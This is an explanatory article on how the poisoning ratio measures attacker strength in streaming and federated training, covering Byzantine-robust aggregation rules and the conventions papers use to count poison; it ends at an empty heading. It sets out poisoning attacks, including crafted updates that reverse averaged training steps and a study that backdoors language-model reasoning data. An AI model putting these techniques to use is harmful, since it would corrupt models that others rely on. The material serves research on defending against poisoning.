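# The poisoning ratio as a measure of attacker capability in streaming and federated training

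## How training on streams and on client updates lets an attacker in

Machine-learning models learn from examples, which developers often collect from strangers. A spam filter trains on mail that anybody can send, and a phone keyboard trains on what millions of users type. Someone who wants the model to fail can therefore contribute bad data. Researchers call this poisoning, and they usually describe the attacker's strength by the poisoning ratio (α), the fraction of the inputs to training that the attacker controls or alters. They use the ratio to report how much an attacker needs to control for an attack to succeed and how much a defence can withstand.

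*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts dataset building, which invites outsiders to contribute, with ordinary computer security, which keeps them out with firewalls and passwords. Some outsiders have been hostile for years. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) counts at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, trying to shift what the filter classified as spam in their favour.

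### A spam filter that trains every day

An organisation might update its spam filter each evening on that day's mail. The filter's parameters are numerical weights, one for each word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability that the message is spam. A loss function assigns a larger loss the further this probability is from the true label. Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the examples. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) calls this average the empirical risk.

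The usual way to search is stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small group of examples, a mini-batch, and works out a gradient for each one, meaning the direction in which a change of the weights would raise that example's loss fastest. It averages these gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If w stands for the weights, b for the number of examples in the mini-batch, g₁ to g_b for their gradients and γ for the step size, one step is

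w_new = w_old − γ · (g₁ + … + g_b) / b

Suppose the mini-batch holds 100 messages, the step size is 0.5, and the filter gives a spam probability of only 0.2 to a message labeled "spam". With the most common loss function for such filters, the gradient for each word in that message is the probability minus the label (1 for spam), or 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Averaging over the mini-batch divides this by 100, giving −0.008, so the step raises the weight of each word in the message by 0.004. The other 99 messages also raise or lower weights in this way. A change of 0.004 is tiny, but the sender controls how many weights it affects by choosing how many words to include.

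A filter that receives ten thousand messages a day takes a hundred training steps, each on a hundred messages. In one-pass training on a stream, the program uses each message once, in order of arrival, and then discards it. A developer with a fixed dataset trains on it many times, and can delete a bad example and retrain from the start. The filter's operator has only the current weights, and any effect earlier mail had on them lasts until training on later mail reverses it.

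An attacker can contribute training data without breaking into the system. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) calls this the contamination assumption, meaning that the attacker can send mail that the victim will train on. The attacker in the paper could write any text in the body of a message but could not control the headers, and the victim correctly labelled every attack message as spam. The target was SpamBayes, a popular filter that counts words instead of following gradients. The paper assumed that an organisation retrained it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail, so the attacker gets in the same way as with the daily filter.

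### One federated round

In federated learning, the developer never receives the training examples. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting where many clients train one model together under a central server while each client's raw data stays where it is. For example, a federated spam filter would train on mailboxes that never leave their owners' phones.

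Training goes in rounds, which Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, set out as follows. Out of N clients in total, the server picks n and sends them the current model. Each of the n runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data for a fixed number of passes. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and sends back the difference, its update. The server combines the n updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, and adds the result to the model:

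θ_new = θ_old + η · (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here θ is the shared model, Δ₁ to Δₙ are the updates, and η is the server's step size. Other ways of combining the updates exist, but as of 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues knew of no deployed application that used anything except the average. The formula resembles the one for the mini-batch, with clients in place of messages. But one update can be the result of many training steps on many messages, and the server receives only the update.

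Federated systems are either cross-device or cross-silo. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other small devices, numbering from thousands to billions. Google's Gboard keyboard was an early example. Avent and colleagues gave typical orders of magnitude for these systems: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them selected by the server for each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model is ready. A given phone will probably take part in training a model once, if at all. In a cross-silo system, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks. There are between two and about a hundred of them, and each can join every round. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still divides federated systems the same way. The number of clients limits which percentages of them an attacker can control. In a consortium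 of 50 hospitals, a single dishonest hospital is already 2% of the clients, so no attacker can control just 1%.

### What the attacker sends, and to what end

Someone who sends mail to the daily filter can only do data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples, because the organisation's own program computes the gradients. The owner of a federated client can also poison data, for instance by marking every newsletter on the phone as spam and letting the unmodified app compute a misleading update. Or the owner can replace the app and send the server any list of numbers, such as the honest update with its sign reversed, which is called model poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues think it realistic to assume that a federated attacker fully controls data, labels and updates, though they add that such an attacker sees only a small fraction of the clients' combined data.

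Attackers also differ in their goals. An availability attack, often called untargeted, aims to make the model perform badly on all inputs. Nelson and colleagues did this to the SpamBayes filter by filling spam with words from ordinary mail, up to an entire English dictionary, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. After adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), they judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

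A targeted attack aims at particular inputs. In the same paper, a dishonest contractor sends spam containing the names of rival firms and their products so that the filter keeps a rival's bid from the customer. When the attacker knew the rival's message well, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time, while other mail could still arrive.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A mail filter with a backdoor might sort mail correctly but pass any message that contains a certain odd phrase. Shejwalkar and colleagues give examples from images, where the trigger can be an artificial mark, such as a small letter F, or something that occurs naturally, such as stripes behind a car.

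### Where the fraction came from

Statisticians were measuring corruption by a fraction before any of these attacks existed. In 1964 Peter Huber asked how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when some of them are wrong. In his contamination model, each measurement comes from the expected bell curve with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown distribution with probability ε. The fraction ε stood for gross errors, such as a miscopied figure. The model has no opponent who looks at the data first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) calls such corruption "oblivious" because the bad distribution does not depend on the sample.

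Computational learning theory introduced an adversary. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) extended his learning algorithms to tolerate a certain rate of error in the examples. Each time the algorithm asks for an example, it has a fixed probability β of getting a bad one, which may come from an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the correct rule and the algorithm's internal state. Over 10,000 messages at β = 1%, the adversary controls about a hundred, though the exact number varies by chance.

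Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then proved an upper limit on β that holds for every algorithm. An algorithm can get the error of its learned rule below ε (here the acceptable error) only if β is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9%.

The spam filter can illustrate the proof, using two possible worlds. In the first, invoices are spam and make up a share ε of all spam, while newsletters are legitimate. In the second, newsletters are spam, with the same share ε, and invoices are legitimate. At every opportunity, the adversary in the first world inserts a newsletter labeled "spam", and the adversary in the second inserts an invoice with that label. In either world, honest examples of the rare kind of spam arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε and planted ones at a rate of β. When these rates are equal, at β = ε/(1 + ε), the spam examples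 look exactly alike in both worlds, and the adversary can make the legitimate examples match in the same way. The algorithm then has to guess which world it is in, however much data it has, and a wrong guess misclassifies a share ε of the spam.

Kearns and Li defended this pessimistic model on practical grounds. They argued that errors may be rare, but hardware failures and broken transmissions can mangle data in unpredictable ways, so it is hard to justify assuming that errors are well behaved. Learning is much easier under that assumption, however. If the errors are only random label flips, efficient algorithms for some classes of rules tolerate any error rate below 50%, a result that Kearns and Li credit to Angluin and Laird. Those algorithms can therefore handle a 30% error rate, whereas the same rate rules out 90% accuracy if an adversary chooses the errors.

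Engineers of distributed computers had meanwhile been counting faulty machines. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) represents the machines as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who may do anything. With ordinary messages, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. With written messages that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors, so the well-known one-third limit applies only to ordinary messages.

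*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to gradient descent. Up to f of the n machines that compute gradients for a server may send arbitrary vectors, chosen with full knowledge of what the others sent. The paper showed that one such machine is enough to defeat a plain average, and proposed a more robust rule. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) covers cases where up to just under half of the machines are faulty, and mentions Google's federated learning as an application.

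*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) is one of the works that replaced the count of Byzantine machines with a fraction, α, of all m machines. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its method needs about 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε² steps to come within ε of the best solution of a convex problem. Adding machines shrinks only the first term. At α = 1%, the second term is larger once there are more than 10,000 machines, and the fraction then matters more than the number of machines.

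Theorists like the fraction partly because it means the same thing for a hundred machines as for a million. The other reason is that they already assume the adversary has maximum knowledge, computing power and coordination, so the fraction is the only quantity left to vary, and a guarantee that holds at a given α covers every weaker attacker with the same α. Under these assumptions, the differences between the old models also shrink. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* proves that Huber's contamination, Valiant's malicious errors and an adversary who inspects the clean sample before adding to it are equivalent, up to polynomial factors in data and computing time. For example, if α is 1% and there are 10,000 messages in total, the last of these adversaries reads the 9,900 honest messages before adding 100.

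Real attackers differ, and they are not maximally capable in every respect, so two attackers who each control 1% of the messages or clients may not be equally strong. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that their percentage did not reflect message length. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected to papers that assume an attacker with 25% of the clients, because for a keyboard app with a billion installations that means 250 million phones. Even 1% would be ten million phones, while 1% of a day's mail at the organisation with the spam filter is a hundred messages, which anyone can send in an afternoon.

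## What the poisoning ratio counts

Suppose 1,000 phones hold 100 labelled messages each and train a spam filter together. An attacker owns ten of the phones and flips 20 labels on each, marking spam as legitimate mail. The attacker controls 1% of the clients, but only 200 of the 100,000 labels, or 0.2%, are false. If the server picks 20 phones for a round and one of them is the attacker's, 5% of the clients in that round are malicious. A paper on this attack could correctly report a poisoning ratio of 0.2%, 1% or 5%.

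The same definition lies behind all three figures:

α = p / (p + c)

The poisoning ratio is p/(p + c), where p is the number of poisoned inputs and c the number of clean ones. Its value depends on what counts as a single input and the period over which inputs are counted. These choices vary between papers, and some papers divide by c alone, so two percentages are comparable only if they use the same formula, unit of input and period.

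### Examples, labels, tokens and clients

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares data poisoning with model poisoning using a unit that covers both. This "gradient generation unit" is any source of a gradient or of something the learner can turn into one. It can be a training example, a machine or a user account, depending on the level of detail. In both kinds of attack, the attacker controls a fraction α of these units. The definition leaves the level of detail open, and for the attacker with ten phones, that choice alone changes α from 1% to 0.2%.

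The 0.2% is the attacker's 1% share of clients multiplied by the 20% of labels flipped on each. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) sets its attacker's budget as a similar product. In the federated case, this multiplication gives the correct share of false labels only if all clients hold the same amount of data. If the attacker's ten phones held 1,000 messages each and the attacker still flipped a fifth of the labels, 1.8% of all labels would be false, while the share of clients would still be 1%. If the attacker sent arbitrary updates instead of flipping labels, only the share of clients would be worth reporting.

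Examples also differ in length. This matters most for language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned datasets that teach a model to reason step by step before it answers. They altered 1% of the examples, or 10 in a set of 1,000 and 200 in a set of 20,000. They changed only the reasoning between the question and the final answer, for instance so that the solution to a chemistry problem also recommended an invented textbook.

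They tried two ways of inserting the new reasoning. One appends it to the old reasoning, which makes the example much longer. If this doubled the length of the altered examples, and all examples were equally long to begin with, the altered examples would contain about 2% of the tokens in the dataset, and the attacker would have written half of those. The other way, their default, has a language model merge the two pieces of reasoning, which lets the attacker keep the length close to normal. So 1% of the examples can contain about 1% or 2% of the tokens. Some studies of language-model pretraining use tokens as the unit.

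### Dividing by the clean inputs or by all of them

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a clean training set of N examples and let the attacker add εN more. Their ε is therefore the ratio of poisoned to clean inputs, r = p/c, and not the poisoned share of the total. Dividing the top and bottom of p/(p + c) by c gives the conversion, and solving for r gives the way back:

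α = r / (1 + r)  and  r = α / (1 − α)

| Added ÷ clean (r) | Added ÷ total (α) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

At 1%, the two conventions differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, so it doesn't matter which one a paper uses. But an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every two clean ones has r = 50% and controls only a third of the training set. Many defences need an honest majority, so confusing the two conventions can reverse a conclusion. An attacker with α = 60% has a majority of the inputs, but one with r = 60% has only 37.5%.

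Lu and colleagues point out that the poisoned share never reaches 100% when an attacker can only add examples to a clean set. Someone who can rewrite the existing examples can poison all of them. This is the normal case in one line of research, where the owners of images alter every one before publishing them so that nobody else can usefully train on them. Lu and colleagues consider adding examples the more realistic attack, because rewriting existing ones would normally mean breaking into the defender's database.

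The added-over-clean convention is also used outside training. *TrustRAG* (2025), which studies systems that look up documents before answering a question, defines the poison rate as planted documents divided by clean ones. Its 80% setting means four planted documents for five clean ones, or 44% of the nine. The system then reads only the five documents it ranks as most relevant, so if all four planted ones are among them, 80% of what it reads is poisoned. In federated learning, the PoisonedFL paper also reports the number of fake clients in its attack relative to the number of genuine ones.

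### Adding one example or replacing one

When an attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, the total number of examples stays the same. Replacing 100 of 10,000 messages gives an α of exactly 1%, and adding 100 to the 10,000 gives 0.99%. The percentages are nearly equal, but replacement also removes 100 honest messages from the training data.

One way to account for the loss is to count insertions and removals separately. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe the usual budget in research on provable defences as a symmetric distance, the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns the clean dataset D into the poisoned one D′:

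distance = |(D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D)|

Adding or deleting a message counts as a distance of one, so replacing a message counts as two. Flipping a label also counts as two, because it removes the message with the old label and inserts the same message with the new one. A spam filter that provably withstands a distance of 100 can therefore withstand 100 added messages but only 50 flipped labels.

Other papers count the same change as one. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, count the positions where the clean and poisoned streams differ. Their budget of K = 50 corresponds to a distance of 100 under a measure that counts each change as two. A reader who takes a guarantee for a distance of 100 to cover 100 altered examples therefore overestimates the defence by a factor of two.

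### A limit on every batch or a total for the run

The daily spam filter from the previous section trains on 10,000 messages, split into 100 mini-batches of 100. A poisoning ratio of 1% could describe either of two attacker budgets, which allow very different attacks.

Bouaziz and colleagues fix the ratio within each batch. At every training step, their attacker appends poisoned inputs to the clean ones so that

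|poisons| / |batch| = α

where the batch includes the poisons. At α = 1%, a mini-batch of 100 contains 99 clean messages and one poisoned one, and this is true of each of the hundred steps.

Wang and Chaudhuri instead let the attacker change at most K examples in total, anywhere in a stream of length T, so the ratio is K/T. With K = 100 and T = 10,000, it is again 1%, but the attacker can now poison every example in one mini-batch and leave the other 99 mini-batches clean. One of the attacks they tested concentrates its poison like this, by searching for the best run of K consecutive examples to change.

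A limit of 1% on every batch implies a limit of 1% on the whole run, but the reverse does not hold. A defence tested only against 1% poisoning in every batch may never have been tested on a fully poisoned batch. If a batch has 32 examples, a strict 1% limit allows no poisoned examples at all. The learner in Wang and Chaudhuri's paper updates after every example, so each batch is one example, either clean or poisoned, and only a limit on the whole run is meaningful.

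Other papers treat the ratio as a probability, as Valiant did. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) assume that each arriving example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. Their motivating case is a large population of users giving feedback to a system, a few of whom are hostile. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) makes the same assumption about each training sample. With ε = 1%, the spam filter's daily total stays close to a hundred poisoned messages, but single mini-batches vary far more. About 37% contain no poisoned messages, and about 8% contain three or more. This budget is looser than a 1% limit on every batch, since some batches exceed 1%, but tighter than a limit on the total alone, since the attacker cannot choose which batches exceed it.

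The number of different poisoned examples at a given ratio also depends on whether the attacker can make new ones during training. Bouaziz and colleagues study an attacker who crafts new examples at every step, and they experiment on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Suppose each batch holds 99 clean images and one poisoned one. A pass through the clean images takes about 505 steps, so after 99 passes the learner has seen as many different poisoned images as clean ones, though the ratio was 1% throughout. An attacker who must finish before training starts gets only about 505 poisoned images at the same ratio, and the learner sees them again on every pass.

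Wang and Feizi doubt that any count is a good measure of an attacker's budget when poisoned data is easy to produce. Somebody who posts bad data on the web can post more of it, and one person can pose as many users. They propose measuring an attack by time instead. Both of their measures start at the first poisoned example: duration runs to the last poisoned example, and earliness runs to the end of data collection. If an organisation collects data until the 30th of the month and an attack runs from the 10th to the 12th, its duration is 3 days and its earliness is 21 days, whether it consists of ten messages or a million. These measures require dates that the attacker cannot forge, such as the time when a server received a message.

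### Attempted and admitted poison

Real systems check their inputs and reject some of them, whereas in the cases so far every poisoned input has reached the learner. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines such checks for models that predict the properties of molecules. Each record in the paper's data describes a molecule twice, as a string of text and as a graph of atoms and bonds. The paper's admission check, ChemGuard, rejects a record if the string describes a chemically impossible molecule or if the string and the graph disagree. Earlier backdoor attacks edited the graph with little regard for chemistry, and their evaluations assumed that every poisoned record would reach the learner.

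Nguyen and colleagues let each attacker try to poison α = 10% of the records and then reported an "effective poisoning rate" (EPR), which they define as

EPR = admitted poisons / attempted poisons

For four older attacks on four datasets, the average rates ranged from about 5% to 26%, even though the researchers had adapted these attacks to aim for valid molecules.

The name invites a misreading. For an older attack called GTA, on a dataset about which compounds pass from the blood into the brain, the nominal ratio was 10% and the effective poisoning rate was 8.14%. This looks as if the poisoned share of the training data had slipped from 10% to about 8%. But the second number is a survival rate among the attempted poisons. If the system drops rejected records and admits all the clean ones, the poisoned share of what is left is

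α_admitted = α · EPR / (1 − α + α · EPR)

which comes to 0.9%. In round numbers, the dataset has about 1,630 training molecules. The attacker tries to poison 163 of them and 13 get through, to join 1,468 clean ones. On the same assumptions, the whole range from 5% to 26% corresponds to between 0.6% and 2.8% of the training data.

With the check in place, GTA's success rate on this dataset fell from 73% to 54%. The researchers also applied the check to the test molecules that carried the trigger and counted each rejected one as a failure, so the drop does not isolate the effect of the smaller ratio.

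Their own attack, ChemBack, has an effective poisoning rate of 100% on every dataset by construction. It runs the check itself while searching for a trigger and submits only records that will pass, and the candidates that fail do not count as attempts. Any attacker who can run the check in private can reach 100% the same way. A low rate therefore shows that an attack was badly prepared for a particular check, but it is little evidence of how much poison a better-prepared attacker could get past it.

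Some checks alter records instead of rejecting them. The learner in Wang and Chaudhuri's paper has a fixed range of allowed values, the feasible set, and moves any example outside it to the nearest point inside. All the attempted poison still enters training, though in a milder form, so the ratio is the same with and without this defence.

### How recent papers state their ratio

Most of these conventions still appear in papers from 2026. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) and *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) present attacks on federated systems, while *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tests poisoning of a malware detector. The table compares their ratios with those of two papers discussed above.

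| Paper | Stated ratio | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouri and colleagues | 20% by default | compromised clients, or fake ones for two rival attacks | all clients |
| Liu and colleagues | 40% by default | compromised clients | all 20 clients |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 1% | examples with altered reasoning | all examples |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10% by default | attempted poisons | raw records, or molecules without the target label |
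| *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* | several values | adversarial samples added | training data |

Mouri and colleagues compare their attack with others at the same percentage, but two of the others, MPAF and PoisonedFL, add fake clients instead of taking over real ones. For these two, the percentage refers to the fake clients injected, and Mouri and colleagues do not say in their description of the experiments whether the total includes them. In a system of 100 clients, an attacker who takes over 20 controls 20% of the total, while one who injects 20 controls only 16.7% of the enlarged total of 120 and would have to inject 25 to reach 20%. MPAF and PoisonedFL could therefore look weaker partly because they had a smaller share of the clients.

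In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, 8 of the 20 clients are malicious, and the server picks 10 clients in each round. If it picks at random, a round could include anywhere from zero to eight malicious clients. But the paper also describes the ratio as setting the mix within each round, which would mean four malicious clients every time, and it is unclear which method the experiments used. The attack starts at round 50 of 200, so malicious clients send about 30% of all the updates in the run, although they make up 40% of the clients. From then on, they train only on poisoned samples. Whether they also hold 40% of the examples depends on how much data each client has, which the experimental setup leaves out.

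The percentage in the malware paper differs from the usual poisoning ratio. The researchers add malicious programs modified to evade detection, and label only a fraction τ of them as harmless. At τ = 0, all the labels are correct and the additions are useful training data. If the modified programs made up 10% of the training data and τ were 20%, only 2% of the data would be mislabelled. The researchers also remove existing samples to keep the two classes balanced, so the denominator is smaller than the original data plus the additions.

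Nguyen and colleagues are careful about admission but less consistent about the total. They introduce α as a fraction of all raw records, then later apply it only to the molecules that do not already have the label the attacker wants. If half the molecules already have that label, an α of 10% is only 5% of the dataset.

Some theoretical work gives no percentage of examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) limits the attacker to n modified or replaced samples, so you need the size of the dataset to turn that limit into a ratio. The paper also assumes that the order of the batches is the same before and after the attack, and its result applies only to that order.

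Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a model that learns a sequence of T tasks, each with its own dataset. The attacker can poison K of the tasks, and a second budget, M, limits the average size of the disturbance in each attack. Neither budget depends on how many examples the attacker alters within a task. An attack is "frequent" if K grows in proportion to T and "infrequent" if K stays below some fixed number however long training continues, so poisoning 1% of the tasks throughout training counts as frequent, just as poisoning half of them does. For frequent attacks that shift the data in a consistent direction, Hu and Duan prove that there are problems on which no method of the type they study can guarantee that the model converges, even when M is bounded. For infrequent attacks, they construct a defence that guarantees convergence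 even if the size of each attack is unlimited.

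## Why averaging responds to a fraction

A learner that averages its inputs gives each of them the same weight, so an attacker's share of the average equals the attacker's share of the inputs. Suppose that an attacker supplies a fraction α of the gradients in a mini-batch and makes each of them equal to v, while the honest gradients average μ. Both v and μ are vectors, with one number for each of the model's weights. The mean of the whole mini-batch is

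mean = (1 − α)μ + αv = μ + α(v − μ)

The attacker therefore shifts the mean by the poisoning ratio α times the distance from the honest average μ to the value v of each poisoned input. An attacker with 1% of the inputs at a distance of 100 shifts the mean as far as one with 10% at a distance of 10, so the ratio alone does not determine the shift.

To make training run backwards at full speed, the attacker has to turn the mean into −μ. Solving the equation for v gives

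v = −(2 − α)μ / α

If the honest inputs average μ, an attacker who controls a fraction α of all inputs can move the overall average to −μ by sending vectors equal to (1 − 2/α)μ. At α = 1%, this is −199μ, and at 0.1% it is −1,999μ. An attacker with a tenth as many inputs can therefore get the same result by sending vectors about ten times as long, so a small ratio is hardly an obstacle if nothing limits their length.

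If no input may be longer than μ, the attacker's best choice is v = −μ, which makes the mean (1 − 2α)μ. An attacker who controls 1% of the inputs then shrinks the step to 0.98μ but doesn't change its direction. To reverse the step, the attacker needs more than half the inputs.

A limit that tight would rarely be practical, because honest gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average is usually much shorter than most of them. If the limit is c times the length of μ, the attacker can reverse the direction of the step once α exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 9% of the inputs for c = 10 and 1% for c = 99.

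### Unlimited updates and norm bounding

A client in federated learning can make its updates as long as it likes unless the server checks their length. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one such client can set the result to any vector if the server uses an average, or any other weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight. To make the average of n updates equal U, the client sends nU minus the sum of the other updates. If the other 99 of 100 clients send updates that average μ, and U = −μ, the client sends −100μ − 99μ = −199μ, as before. The attack still works if the server weights clients by the size of their data, though the numbers change.

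An attacker who does not know the other updates cannot reach U exactly, but can still ruin the model by sending any long enough vector. One client can do this however many clients there are, so the breakdown point of the plain average (the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push it arbitrarily far) is effectively zero.

Norm bounding makes the ratio matter again. The server sets a maximum length C, shrinks every longer update to that length without changing its direction, and then averages as usual. The malicious updates can now contribute at most αC to the average, so halving α halves their largest possible contribution. An average of bounded updates has no breakdown point, because even an attacker who controls every client cannot make it longer than C. But the average can point the wrong way at a much lower ratio, as the example with c = 10 showed, so a high breakdown point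 doesn't guarantee that the model will learn anything useful.

An attacker who only flips labels can change the gradient by a limited amount, even if the server does nothing to defend itself. In the daily spam filter, flipping a message's label changes the gradient for each of its words by exactly 1. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for the multi-class version of this model. That limit depends on the number of classes and the size of the input features, and it holds even if the attacker flips every label on a client. A sender who also controls the features can cause a larger change, for example by repeating a word hundreds of times if the filter counts repetitions.

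### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A server can also replace the average with an aggregation rule that discounts outliers. For example, suppose five honest clients propose changing one model weight by 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7 thousandths, which average 4. If two malicious clients both send −500, the plain average of all seven falls to −140.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. Here the sorted values are −500, −500, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7, and the median is 3. As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median is either an honest value or lies between two honest values, so the attacker cannot push it outside the honest range.

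The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. If β is 2/7, the server drops the two lowest and two highest values, and the average of 2, 3 and 4 is again 3. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved guarantees for both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The trimmed mean requires α ≤ β < 1/2, so the operator has to choose β without knowing α, and setting it too high discards honest information. The median doesn't require this choice, but its guarantee holds only when α is somewhat less than half, by a margin that shrinks as the number of clients and the data on each of them grow.

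Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. The server then uses only the update with the lowest total as its step. In the example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each update has three neighbours. The honest value 3 has 2, 4 and 4 as neighbours and scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the lowest. Each −500 has the other −500 nearby, but its remaining two neighbours are about 500 away, so its score is over 500,000.

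Krum must count only the nearest neighbours. If the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, one attacker could send −500 and the other −80, which is the average of the seven resulting values. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server would choose −80. With Krum, the attacker at −500 is too far away to affect the scores of the honest updates.

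Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so it covers up to 48 malicious clients out of 100, but only three out of ten and none out of four. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) therefore counts a training round as unsafe if too few clients take part, even when the malicious fraction is low. The guarantee also requires the honest updates to agree closely. For seven clients and f = 2, their typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about 14% of that gradient's length, according to Blanchard and colleagues' formula.

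The attackers in the example gain little by sending extreme values. If both send 2 instead of −500, they look like honest clients, and the results are as follows:

| Rule | Both attackers send −500 | Both attackers send 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −140 | 3.4 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3 |
| Krum | 3 | 2 |

The honest average is 4. Krum does worse against the less extreme false value, because three clients now report 2 and each has two neighbours at a distance of zero. Researchers have designed attacks on robust rules that use such inconspicuous values.

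Yin and colleagues tested the median and trimmed mean against attackers who avoided extreme values. They spread the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at random over 40 machines, and on two of them (5%) they replaced each label y with 9 − y. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack. Under attack, it reached 76.8% with the plain average, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

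### Damage below the breakdown point

In the example with seven clients, two attackers are too few to break any of the three robust rules, but all three still return a value below the honest average of 4. No rule can avoid such errors entirely, because the server does not know which clients are honest.

Suppose that 90 of 100 clients send 0 and ten send 1, and that the server must tolerate ten malicious clients. If the ten that sent 1 are malicious, every honest client sent 0, and the server should return exactly 0. But those ten may equally well be honest, and ten of the clients that sent 0 may be malicious. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11, and a server that returns 0 is off by that amount.

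Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this kind of error with a robustness coefficient κ*. They take the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average and divide it by the honest spread, which is the average squared distance of the honest inputs from their own average. The coefficient is the largest value that this quotient can take for any set of inputs. They show that every rule with a finite coefficient satisfies

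κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f)

The case with ten ones reaches this lower limit. The squared error is 0.0123 and the honest spread is 0.0988, which gives 0.125, or 10/80. For 100 clients, the limit rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Lowest possible κ* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 49 | 24.5 |

A defence that "tolerates" 49%, meaning that it does not break down, may still have a squared error about 25 times the honest spread. Going from 10% to 40% raises the lowest possible coefficient sixteenfold.

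Actual rules do worse than the lower limit. For ten malicious clients out of 100, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's coefficient between about 1.2 and 6.6. Even with one malicious client it is at least 0.98, because Krum uses a single client's update and loses the benefit of averaging. Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum, which averages the updates with the lowest Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove it robust. If it averages 90 of the 100 updates, its coefficient with ten malicious clients is between 0.5 and about 2.6.

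The harm also depends on how much error there would be without an attacker. Yin and colleagues proved that, when each of n clients holds k examples from the same source, no algorithm can in general reduce the error in the model's weights below the order of

(α + 1/√n) / √k

With 100 clients, 1/√n is 10%. Poisoning by 1% of them then adds little to the error from limited data, but at α = 10% the two terms in the error bound are equal. This bound applies to strongly convex problems, whose loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

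Rules that treat each weight separately can perform worse on large models, because an attacker can cause a small error in every weight at once, and these errors add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights if the only assumption about honest gradients is that their variance in every direction is limited. The best methods avoid this growth, so for a model with a million weights, their error can be about a thousand times smaller at the same α.

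### Clients with different data

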